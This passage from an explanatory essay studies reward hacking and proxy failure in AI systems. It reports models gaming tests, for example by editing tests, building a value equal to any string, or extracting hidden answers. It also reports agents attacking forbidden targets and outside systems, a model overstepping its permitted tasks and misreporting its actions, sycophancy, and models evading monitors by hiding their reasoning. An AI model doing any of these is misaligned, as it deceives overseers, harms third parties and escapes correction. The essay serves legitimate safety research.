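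Repeated correction can also make some overestimates useful. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that adds one new comparison each round and refits the reward model to all the comparisons so far. Among reward models that fit about equally well, the method favours those under which a policy could earn a high reward. The policy is therefore more likely to try answers that might be very good, and the next judgements lower their scores if they aren't. Coste and colleagues' cautious ensembles instead avoid answers whose quality is uncertain. Optimism is better only if trying a bad answer does little harm.

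### When updating a proxy guarantees improvement

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, whose theorem on omitted goods shows how much damage a fixed proxy can do, also analyse a version of their model in which a person can revise the proxy. At regular intervals, the person looks at the state of the world and can keep the proxy, replace it or switch the robot off.

Without further assumptions, the only safe choice is to switch the robot off immediately. Between two checks, it might destroy a huge amount of an omitted good for a tiny gain in the proxy. The result is better if the robot is efficient, because a proxy made up of the goods that currently matter most then works within some region around the current state, as described earlier. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that repeated updating guarantees improvement as long as the robot cannot leave that region between checks:

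$$\text{speed} \times \text{time between checks} \le \text{radius of the region}$$

The earlier example with three goods and square roots shows why speed matters. Suppose the robot starts at (3, 3, 6) with nothing unspent, where the true value is 5.91 out of a possible 6. Each day it takes half a unit from *c* and splits it equally between *a* and *b*. If a person checks every day and stops the robot after it passes the best allocation, (4, 4, 4), the true value is at most about 0.006 below the maximum. If the person returns after twelve days, *c* is gone and the true value has fallen to 4.90, which is lower than at the start.

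This theorem guarantees some improvement, but not a particular amount. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the process converges to the best possible state if the robot also leaves every good outside the current proxy untouched. In each round, the person gives the robot a proxy containing only the good that currently matters most per unit of resources and the one that matters least. From (3, 3, 6), the robot first balances *a* against *c* to reach (4.5, 3, 4.5). It then balances *b* against one of the others to reach (3.75, 3.75, 4.5), and further rounds approach (4, 4, 4).

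Both results assume that the person can see the whole state, including the goods that the proxy omits, and knows how much each one matters. The proxy is incomplete only because the person can't put everything into it. If the person also overlooks the omitted goods, the guarantee no longer applies. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add that the robot must not interfere with the person's ability to change the proxy.

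### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

New feedback can also make a proxy worse, as happened with GPT-4o, a model in OpenAI's ChatGPT. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made the model sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of several reward signals. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give to answers, along with changes involving memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI said in its first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term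 feedback.

A small change in weights can reverse what a combined reward favours. Suppose, for illustration, that the main signal lowers a flattering answer's score by 1 and user ratings raise it by 2. Flattery then increases the total reward once user ratings have more than a third of the weight. Yet the ratings were recent judgements by real users, the kind of evidence the loop is supposed to supply.

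The update went through several checks before release.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |
| Specific test for sycophancy | None in the release process |

OpenAI had to choose between the numbers and the testers' impressions. It released the update because users had responded well, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

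OpenAI monitored the model over the weekend and by Sunday 27 April could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The whole episode lasted about five days. OpenAI then began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process, and committed to blocking future releases over behavioural problems even when user trials look good.

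The bounded reading predicts this kind of outcome. But even this fairly obvious failure passed the quantitative checks, and a subtler one might have lasted much longer. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, and restoring the old model could not undo anything they had already done on the new one's advice.

### Automated repair

Repairs also take researchers' time, so Anthropic has tested whether AI agents can find them. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, studied ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. For each, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. The agents read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model, with about 30 minutes of training per attempt.

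The agents saw their scores on three to five benchmarks for the behaviour they were trying to fix. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap to perfect performance a method closed. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, so a method scored zero if its performance on any benchmark failed to improve. They rejected methods that significantly harmed the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

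The best methods closed between 26% of the gap (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking). Chen and colleagues checked these gains on a further benchmark for each behaviour, which the agents never saw. The top-scoring methods beat the untrained model on all ten of these hidden benchmarks. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. In almost every case, they also appeared in Petri, an automated tool that uses adversarial conversations to draw out bad behaviour. But when the agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. Using several different proxies and keeping another one hidden therefore seems to help.

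The agents' methods also outperformed ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, but the comparison favoured the agents. The researchers had up to eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' score was the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, and picking the best tends to overstate how good the winning method is.

Some agents tried to exploit the proxy they were supposed to improve. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping that random variation would raise its score. Others imitated a benchmark's format or tried to mislead the automated reviewer. None of these attempts became a reported method. The monitor relied partly on the agents' written reasoning, and Anthropic warns that future models may not reveal their intentions there.

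In an early test, agents built on Claude Sonnet 5 tried to repair an unfinished version of Opus 4.8, a more capable model. In about 60 hours and with only about 2,400 training examples, they closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. But the agents were optimising their Petri score directly, so the 65% is a score on the proxy and is weaker evidence than the results on hidden benchmarks.

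Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the approach depends on having a benchmark for the failure. An agent cannot improve its score on a problem that nobody has identified or that occurs too rarely to measure. They also didn't test whether the repairs would survive extensive further training on other tasks. Some failures may appear only during work that lasts for days, which would make each repair much slower to test.

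### Who judges the correction?

Correcting a proxy requires a judge, whether a crowdworker, a gold model, a user or a benchmark, and the judge's verdict is also a proxy. Suppose the head teacher from the first example stops trusting exam marks and sends inspectors into lessons. Teachers can then prepare special lessons for the inspectors. If the head checks the inspectors' reports against parents' opinions, the school can start trying to please parents instead. Any statement of the "real" goal that is precise enough to check the current measure is another measure. On this view, correction never replaces the proxy with the true objective, and a strong optimiser will eventually exploit the last judge's errors.

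The premise is right, but the damage may still be limited. Wentworth's bound for a proxy that is close everywhere shows by how much. Suppose that, on every answer optimisation can reach, the reward model is within ε₁ of the judge and the judge is within ε₂ of the true value. The reward model is then within ε₁ + ε₂ of the true value, so maximising its score loses at most

$$2(\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2)$$

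Retraining can reduce the reward model's largest error, ε₁, but not the judge's, ε₂. If the judge's largest error is 1, reducing the reward model's from 5 to 0.5 lowers the maximum loss from 12 to 3. Further retraining can't guarantee a loss below 2. How much harm is possible therefore depends on how wrong the judge can be, and an imperfect judge may still be good enough.

A judge also stays informative for longer if nobody optimises against it, because a developer who consults the same check in every round gradually turns it into a target. Chen and colleagues did not optimise directly against their hidden benchmark, which is partly why it worked. They still put it under some selection pressure by using its scores to choose among the leading methods before testing them with Petri and on larger models. They therefore treated Petri, which they had not used to choose methods, as the real test.

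Another reply is that a judge only needs to be right about the outcomes the system can reach before the next check, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. The developer can replace the judge when conditions change, provided there is a way to tell when it has stopped working.

These replies are weakest when the judge keeps missing the same errors. Suppose a model has 100 flaws, of which raters can see 80. If each round of correction removes half of the visible flaws, 10 visible and 20 hidden flaws remain after three rounds. The model has 70% fewer flaws, but the hidden share has risen from a fifth to two-thirds. Training adds more hidden flaws if they win raters' approval, as the convincing wrong answers did in Wen and colleagues' experiments. Wolf and colleagues' experiment could not detect this problem because the gold model both judged the answers and defined the truth.

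### Three conditions for correction

For correction to keep a proxy useful, someone has to be able to see its failures, undo the harm they cause, and repair them faster than optimisation finds new ones. A simple model shows how these conditions interact. Suppose optimisation finds λ new failures in each round and developers repair a share *q* of those that already exist. The number of unrepaired failures, *N*, changes as follows:

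$$N_{t+1} = (1-q)\,N_t + \lambda$$

If λ new failures appear each round and developers repair a fraction *q* of the existing ones, the number of failures settles at λ/*q*. With 10 new failures per round, it settles at 20 if developers repair half and at 100 if they repair a tenth. The system never becomes free of failures, but it doesn't keep getting worse. For failures that nobody can see, *q* is zero, and the number grows by λ every round.

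Repairs can also cause new failures, as OpenAI's attempt to make better use of user feedback did. If each repair introduces *r* new failures on average, the total settles at

$$\frac{\lambda}{q(1-r)}$$

With *r* at 0.5, the number of unrepaired failures doubles, from 20 to 40 in the example. If *r* is 1 or more, the number grows without limit, no matter how quickly developers work. Tests for side effects, such as Chen and colleagues' checks on general capabilities, help keep *r* low.

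Even if repairs keep failures from accumulating, a single failure can cause irreversible harm. Suppose there are always 20 unrepaired failures, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per round of causing such harm. Over 100 rounds, the chance of irreversible harm is about 18%. If developers repaired every existing failure in each round, the number would settle at 10 and the risk would be about 10%. Faster repair reduces the risk but can't remove it, because in this model every failure exists for a round before anyone repairs it.

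How far a developer can rely on correction therefore depends on what the system is doing. A developer can discard a bad summary during training, and OpenAI could restore the previous version of GPT-4o. But if Marklund and colleagues' hypothetical coding agent disables a power grid's safety limits, improving the reward model later won't undo the blackout. A developer could let such an agent make its mistakes in simulation first, but that works only if the failures also show up in the simulator and the agent can't tamper with it. The agent in Marklund and colleagues' example did tamper with its simulator.

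## Does proxy failure get worse as systems become more capable?

Tampering with a simulator takes skill, so a weaker coding agent with the same flawed reward might never manage it. "More optimisation" can therefore mean pushing one system harder against a proxy, as in most experiments on turning points, or building a more capable system, which may carry out strategies that the old one couldn't, however long it trained.

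Gao and colleagues compared language models of two sizes and found almost the same turning point for both. But those models could only write text for a reward model to score. They couldn't edit files or rewrite tests, so the larger one had few new ways to exploit the proxy.

### Larger agents in four simulations

The best-known early evidence on capability comes from Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They trained reinforcement learning agents to control cars on a highway, set social-distancing rules during a COVID outbreak, give insulin to a diabetic patient and play the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed proxies for these tasks. Some gave the right considerations the wrong weights, some measured a different quantity from the true reward, and one monitored only part of the road. They then enlarged the agents' networks by a factor of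 100 to 10,000, depending on the task.

| Simulation | Flawed proxies | Led to low true reward | Sudden drop as agents grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| COVID response | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Riverraid | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Insulin | 1 | 1 | 0 |

One traffic proxy rewarded high average speed, when the true aim was short journey times. Suppose 19 cars are travelling at 20 metres per second and another car wants to join them. If it merges and everyone slows to 18, the average speed is 18. If it stays stopped on the slip road forever, the average across all 20 cars is 19. In the simulation, smaller agents merged. Beyond a certain size, agents stopped the merging cars instead, which raised the average speed but made the average journey take much longer.

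Pan and colleagues also varied capability by changing how precisely agents could act and how well they could observe their environment. When a traffic agent could control acceleration more precisely, the proxy score stayed roughly constant and the true reward fell. Giving the agent in the COVID simulation better information about infections had a similar but weaker effect. In both cases, a developer who watched only the proxy would have missed the decline in true reward.

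Greater capability did not always do harm. One Riverraid proxy rewarded the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger agents steered better and survived longer, so they passed more checkpoints and raised the game score, which was the true reward. The other Riverraid proxy gave too little weight to smooth movement. It caused no misalignment when the researchers varied the agents' size, but prolonged training on it lowered the true reward after an initial rise, so a proxy that works for larger agents can still fail under longer training.

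The five failures also differ in seriousness. In the insulin simulation, larger agents reduced the patient's medical risk. They failed because Pan and colleagues defined the true reward as low cost, for a patient who couldn't afford much insulin. At the paper's prices, preventing one emergency visit pays for about 4,200 units of insulin, and the larger agents used more insulin than this reduction in risk justified. The sudden drops show larger agents doing worse than smaller ones, but not necessarily worse than an untrained one.

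### Why a small gain in ability can cause a large drop

A simplified model shows how a sudden drop can happen. Suppose a task earns either full marks or none. Honest work earns full marks with probability *q*. An exploit works with probability *p*, but a checker catches a working exploit with probability *d*, in which case it earns nothing. The exploit has the higher average score when

$$p(1-d) > q$$

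Training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more common. With no checker and *q* at 0.6, honest work scores higher when *p* is 0.59, and the exploit scores higher when *p* is 0.61. If the exploit has no real value, the true score falls from 0.6 to zero when the system switches to it, while the proxy score hardly changes.

Capability can also make exploits less attractive, because it raises *q*, the chance that honest work succeeds, as well as *p*, the chance that an exploit does. A system that succeeds honestly 95% of the time gains from an exploit only if the exploit works more often than that. A checker that catches half of all exploits removes the incentive to use them on any task where honest work succeeds at least half the time. The incentive is strongest on tasks the system can't do honestly, because *q* is zero and any exploit that sometimes works scores higher on average.

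### Tasks that no honest answer can pass

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, tested language models on tasks of this kind. They took programming problems from two existing benchmarks and changed the tests to contradict the written instructions. In the "one-off" version, a single test checks for a wrong value. In the "conflicting" version, two tests require different results from the same code. The prompt told models to follow the instructions, leave the tests alone and stop if they found a flawed test. A solution that passes must therefore have broken the rules, and the cheating rate is the share of solutions that pass.

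OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off tasks from SWE-bench, which uses real software projects with many files. It cheated on only three of the 103 one-off tasks (2.9%) from LiveCodeBench, which uses self-contained puzzles. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, it cheated on 54%, close to the 50% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 49% for OpenAI's o3.

Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that detected a particular test, or that changed its answer based on how many times it had run. In one case, GPT-5 created a value that counted as equal to any string, so two contradictory tests both passed.

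Zhong and colleagues conclude that stronger models generally cheat more, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older and less capable Sonnet 3.7. The cheating rate counts only successful attempts, so part of any rise with capability may come from models succeeding more often when they try to cheat, rather than trying more often.

Cheating rates depended as much on the test conditions as on the model. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, stricter wording cut GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1% but left o3's at 33%. Letting models hand an impossible SWE-bench task back to a person cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but reduced Opus 4.1's much less. Hiding the tests almost eliminated cheating but also lowered scores on the original, possible tasks.

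### What reasoning training adds

Models from different developers differ in many ways, which makes comparisons between them hard to interpret. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) reduced these differences by testing four pairs of open models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by giving the first further reinforcement learning, mainly to improve its reasoning. Every model faced eight situations where an unintended action would score well. In one, a sales assistant could reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. In another, a model had to summarise several articles, one of which was missing, and a crude checker would accept an invented summary.

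The second model exploited the scoring more often in all four pairs, with relative increases of between 32% and 170%. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% elsewhere. Much of the training had used coding problems, so the models may have learned to exploit scoring there. But the first models also struggled to make progress in the more complicated settings, so they may have exploited the scoring less partly because they didn't get far enough to have the chance. Reasoning training evidently changes both a model's abilities and its tendencies, and the comparison doesn't fully separate the two.

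A cleaner comparison is between the same model at different levels of reasoning effort. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested six models this way. All six exploited the scoring more at high effort than at low effort, although the error bars overlapped for three. Every model also had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced exploitation, and the two Claude models exploited the scoring at least as often with no reasoning as at any other level. Extra reasoning can give a model the chance to reconsider an exploit as well as to find one.

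### GPT-5.6 Sol and the price of cheating in measurement

Cheating has become common enough to interfere with measurements of capability. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*). METR (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher rate of detected cheating than any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another, it hid exploits in its trial submissions to reveal the secret tests.

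| How METR counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. Discarding the attempts doesn't solve the problem, because it leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from other evidence, including benchmark scores that OpenAI shared, that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones.

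Passing a test is the proxy here. The model's time horizon was 270 hours when detected cheating counted as success and 11.3 hours when it counted as failure, which shows how misleading the proxy can be if nobody looks for cheating. Even the lower figure is about the same as Claude Opus 4.6's, so the cheating exaggerated an ability the model did have.

### Do hacking rates rise from one model to the next?

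When developers release a model, they publish a system card, which describes the model's capabilities and risks. Several system cards from 2026 compare the new model's hacking rates with those of an earlier model. The Claude figures below come from *Reward Hacking*, a third party's summary of Anthropic's published results. The other figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and were measured at the highest reasoning effort.

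| Test | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| | *Claude Opus 4.6* | *Claude Mythos Preview* |
| Impossible coding problems | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| The same, with a prompt against hacking | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Impossible tasks on a computer screen | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| The same, with a prompt against hacking | 31.6% | 3.8% |
| | *GPT-5.6 Sol* | *GPT-6 Astra* |
| Attacks a forbidden target when the assigned one is too hard | 55.4% | 0% |
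| Works around a warning or a denial of access | 64% | 19% |
| Tries to get past a monitor that has blocked a command | 5% | 0% |

The rate falls in every row, even though the later model in each group is more capable. The forbidden-target test is the most informative. OpenAI took some of the hardest problems in a hacking benchmark and planted a second copy of the answer in a nearby system that the model had no permission to attack. Astra solved the assigned problem honestly in only 1.3% of attempts, so being better at solving the problems honestly can't explain why it took the shortcut less often. The rate must have fallen because training made Astra less inclined to take the shortcut, or because Astra recognised the situation as a test.

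OpenAI found some evidence for both. It had penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in training on other tasks, without building training tasks to match this one. Astra's written reasoning on this test also often discussed how the task had been set up, mainly whether it was deliberately impossible. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers who investigated OpenAI's Hugging Face incident (described below), wrote of the result that he did "not find it encouraging" to see specific misbehaviours fall from a high rate to about zero, Transformer reports. METR had made a related point about GPT-5.6 Sol in June. It said the model's crude, visible cheating suggested that OpenAI could also catch worse behaviour, but warned that a future model with far fewer visible faults might have learned to evade detection.

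The system card also includes a less favourable result from the UK's AI Security Institute, which placed Astra in simulated hacking challenges where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked open-source software outside the challenge, in some cases inventing identities to get malicious code accepted. When the instructions explicitly ruled out internet access, it made such attacks in 2 of 500 runs. There is no matching figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the result shows that Astra's restraint has limits, but not that hacking has increased. Astra often suspected that the environment was simulated, and it is unclear how much this affected its behaviour.

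Results from ordinary coding work also conflict. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, compared models' scores under a standard test set-up and a stricter one. It found reward hacking "far more common" in newer models, though GPT models showed no similar escalation. Claude Opus 4.8, at its highest setting, passed 91.2% of tests under the standard set-up and 82.0% under the strict one. OpenAI, by contrast, replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 73 times for Sol and 34 times for Astra, but flagged searches for passwords and other credentials more often for Astra.

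These figures don't follow a single trend. Rates have fallen on several tests that resemble known failures, as they should after repeated correction. But Cursor found more hacking in newer models outside the GPT family, and reasoning training raised the rate in all four pairs of open models. Rates also don't measure severity, so a system that exploits its scorer half as often may do more damage if each exploit has wider effects.

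### The incidents of 2026

Some failures reached real systems. In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR concluded in August that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test's scorer worked. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI's agents also broke into Australia's public health insurance system and posted images from ChatGPT users on photo-sharing sites in more than 50 instances.

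These incidents come closest to irreversible harm as the first section describes it, since a developer can retrain a model but can't be sure of recovering images that others may have copied. They are weaker evidence about proxies, because an agent may leave its permitted environment either to pursue a score or because it has read a vague instruction too broadly. METR's finding supports the first explanation for the Hugging Face incident, but it doesn't settle the other cases.

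On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model went beyond its permitted tasks without checking back and sometimes described its actions inaccurately. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

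Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* adds that the model had improved on an earlier problem, "model laziness". Both changes could have the same source. If training rewards an agent for finishing work its predecessors abandoned, it may also reward it for pressing on when it should stop and ask. This is conjecture, because OpenAI had yet to investigate the cause. Engadget reports that the company planned to keep the underlying model and use further reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour.

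OpenAI had called one model its most aligned, but a successor did worse on honesty and scope, so progress on these can reverse within a month. However, OpenAI found the problem in testing before release, which it had failed to do with GPT-4o in 2025.

### Real gains and better judges

The same systems that exploit their tests have also improved on tests that are hard to exploit. Claude Opus 4.8 kept about nine-tenths of its passes when Cursor tightened the rules. The ARC Prize Foundation tests how well models handle unfamiliar environments. In a statement that OpenAI published, the foundation's Greg Kamradt called GPT-6 Astra the best model the foundation had tested and a "meaningful step change" in performance. Training against imperfect proxies produced these gains, so greater capability has not made such proxies useless.

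Someone can check the results of tests like these, however, so success on them is weak evidence about goals that nobody can verify. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* cites a study of twelve leading models in which the larger ones flattered users more. The survey attributes this to better reasoning, which lets a model infer a user's opinions more accurately and repeat them. If raters reward agreement, the reasoning that improves a model's answers also helps it exploit the raters.

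Better models can make better judges. Zhong and colleagues gave two Claude models the same instructions for spotting cheating in their SWE-bench tasks. Sonnet 4 caught between 42% and 50% of cases, and the stronger Opus 4 caught between 57% and 65%. Taking the midpoint of each range, the share of cheating that goes unnoticed falls from 54% to 39%, but a 38% rise in the amount of cheating would bring the number of unnoticed cases back to its earlier level.

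Two further results limit this defence. The survey reports that reward models that reason before scoring do better on test comparisons than those that don't, but this advantage shrinks, and often reverses, once developers train a policy against them. A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on answers from a policy trained to score well with it. In one of Zhong and colleagues' examples, Claude Opus 4.1 cited "backward compatibility" to justify code that contradicted its instructions, and Opus 4 accepted the excuse.

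How much a judge catches also depends on the evidence available to it. OpenAI's monitors read a model's written reasoning as well as its actions, and OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than its predecessors to write down anything incriminating. Astra could also do more than they could without written reasoning. With less to read, a stronger judge may catch less than a weaker one did.

### Sudden or gradual?

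Pan and colleagues' four sudden drops are the best evidence that a proxy collapses beyond some threshold. Most of the later evidence looks gradual. Gao and colleagues' average scores followed smooth curves, and extra reasoning raised exploitation only slightly. But many of the newer comparisons can't distinguish a steady rise from a sudden jump, because a higher rate in the second of two models fits either. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues likewise compared models before and after reasoning training, so their results don't show whether exploitation rises smoothly during it.

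Both patterns can occur at once. In the simplified model above, suppose there is no checker and a system faces 100 tasks, on which its chance of honest success is spread evenly from 0 to 1. If its exploits work 20% of the time, they are the better choice on about 20 tasks, and if they work 30% of the time, on about 30. On any one task the system switches suddenly from honest work to exploitation, while the average across tasks changes smoothly. A developer who tracks only the average would see a modest trend and miss a complete collapse on one important task.

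A sudden collapse across many tasks is most likely when the tasks share a weakness. GPT-5's value, which counted as equal to any string, would pass every test that compares it with a string. If a thousand training tasks rely on tests of that kind, finding that exploit once changes the best strategy on all of them. Checks with different flaws would make the change more gradual, because the system would have to find a new exploit for each.

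The hacking rates also show that a sharp change need not be permanent or harmful. The rate on OpenAI's forbidden-target test fell from 55.4% to zero, which is as abrupt as any of the drops Pan and colleagues reported, and this fall was what the developer wanted. Capability influences how a proxy fails, but training and the wording of instructions can change the hacking rate substantially at a given level of capability.

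Extrapolating from weaker systems is still risky, since the true reward may fall with little warning. Pan and colleagues tried to detect the change by comparing an agent's actions with those of a smaller agent that people had already judged acceptable. Their best result was on a traffic task, where two detectors ranked a problematic agent as more suspicious than an acceptable one 89% of the time. But each of the three detectors they reported scored below 60% on at least one task, and guessing would score 50%.
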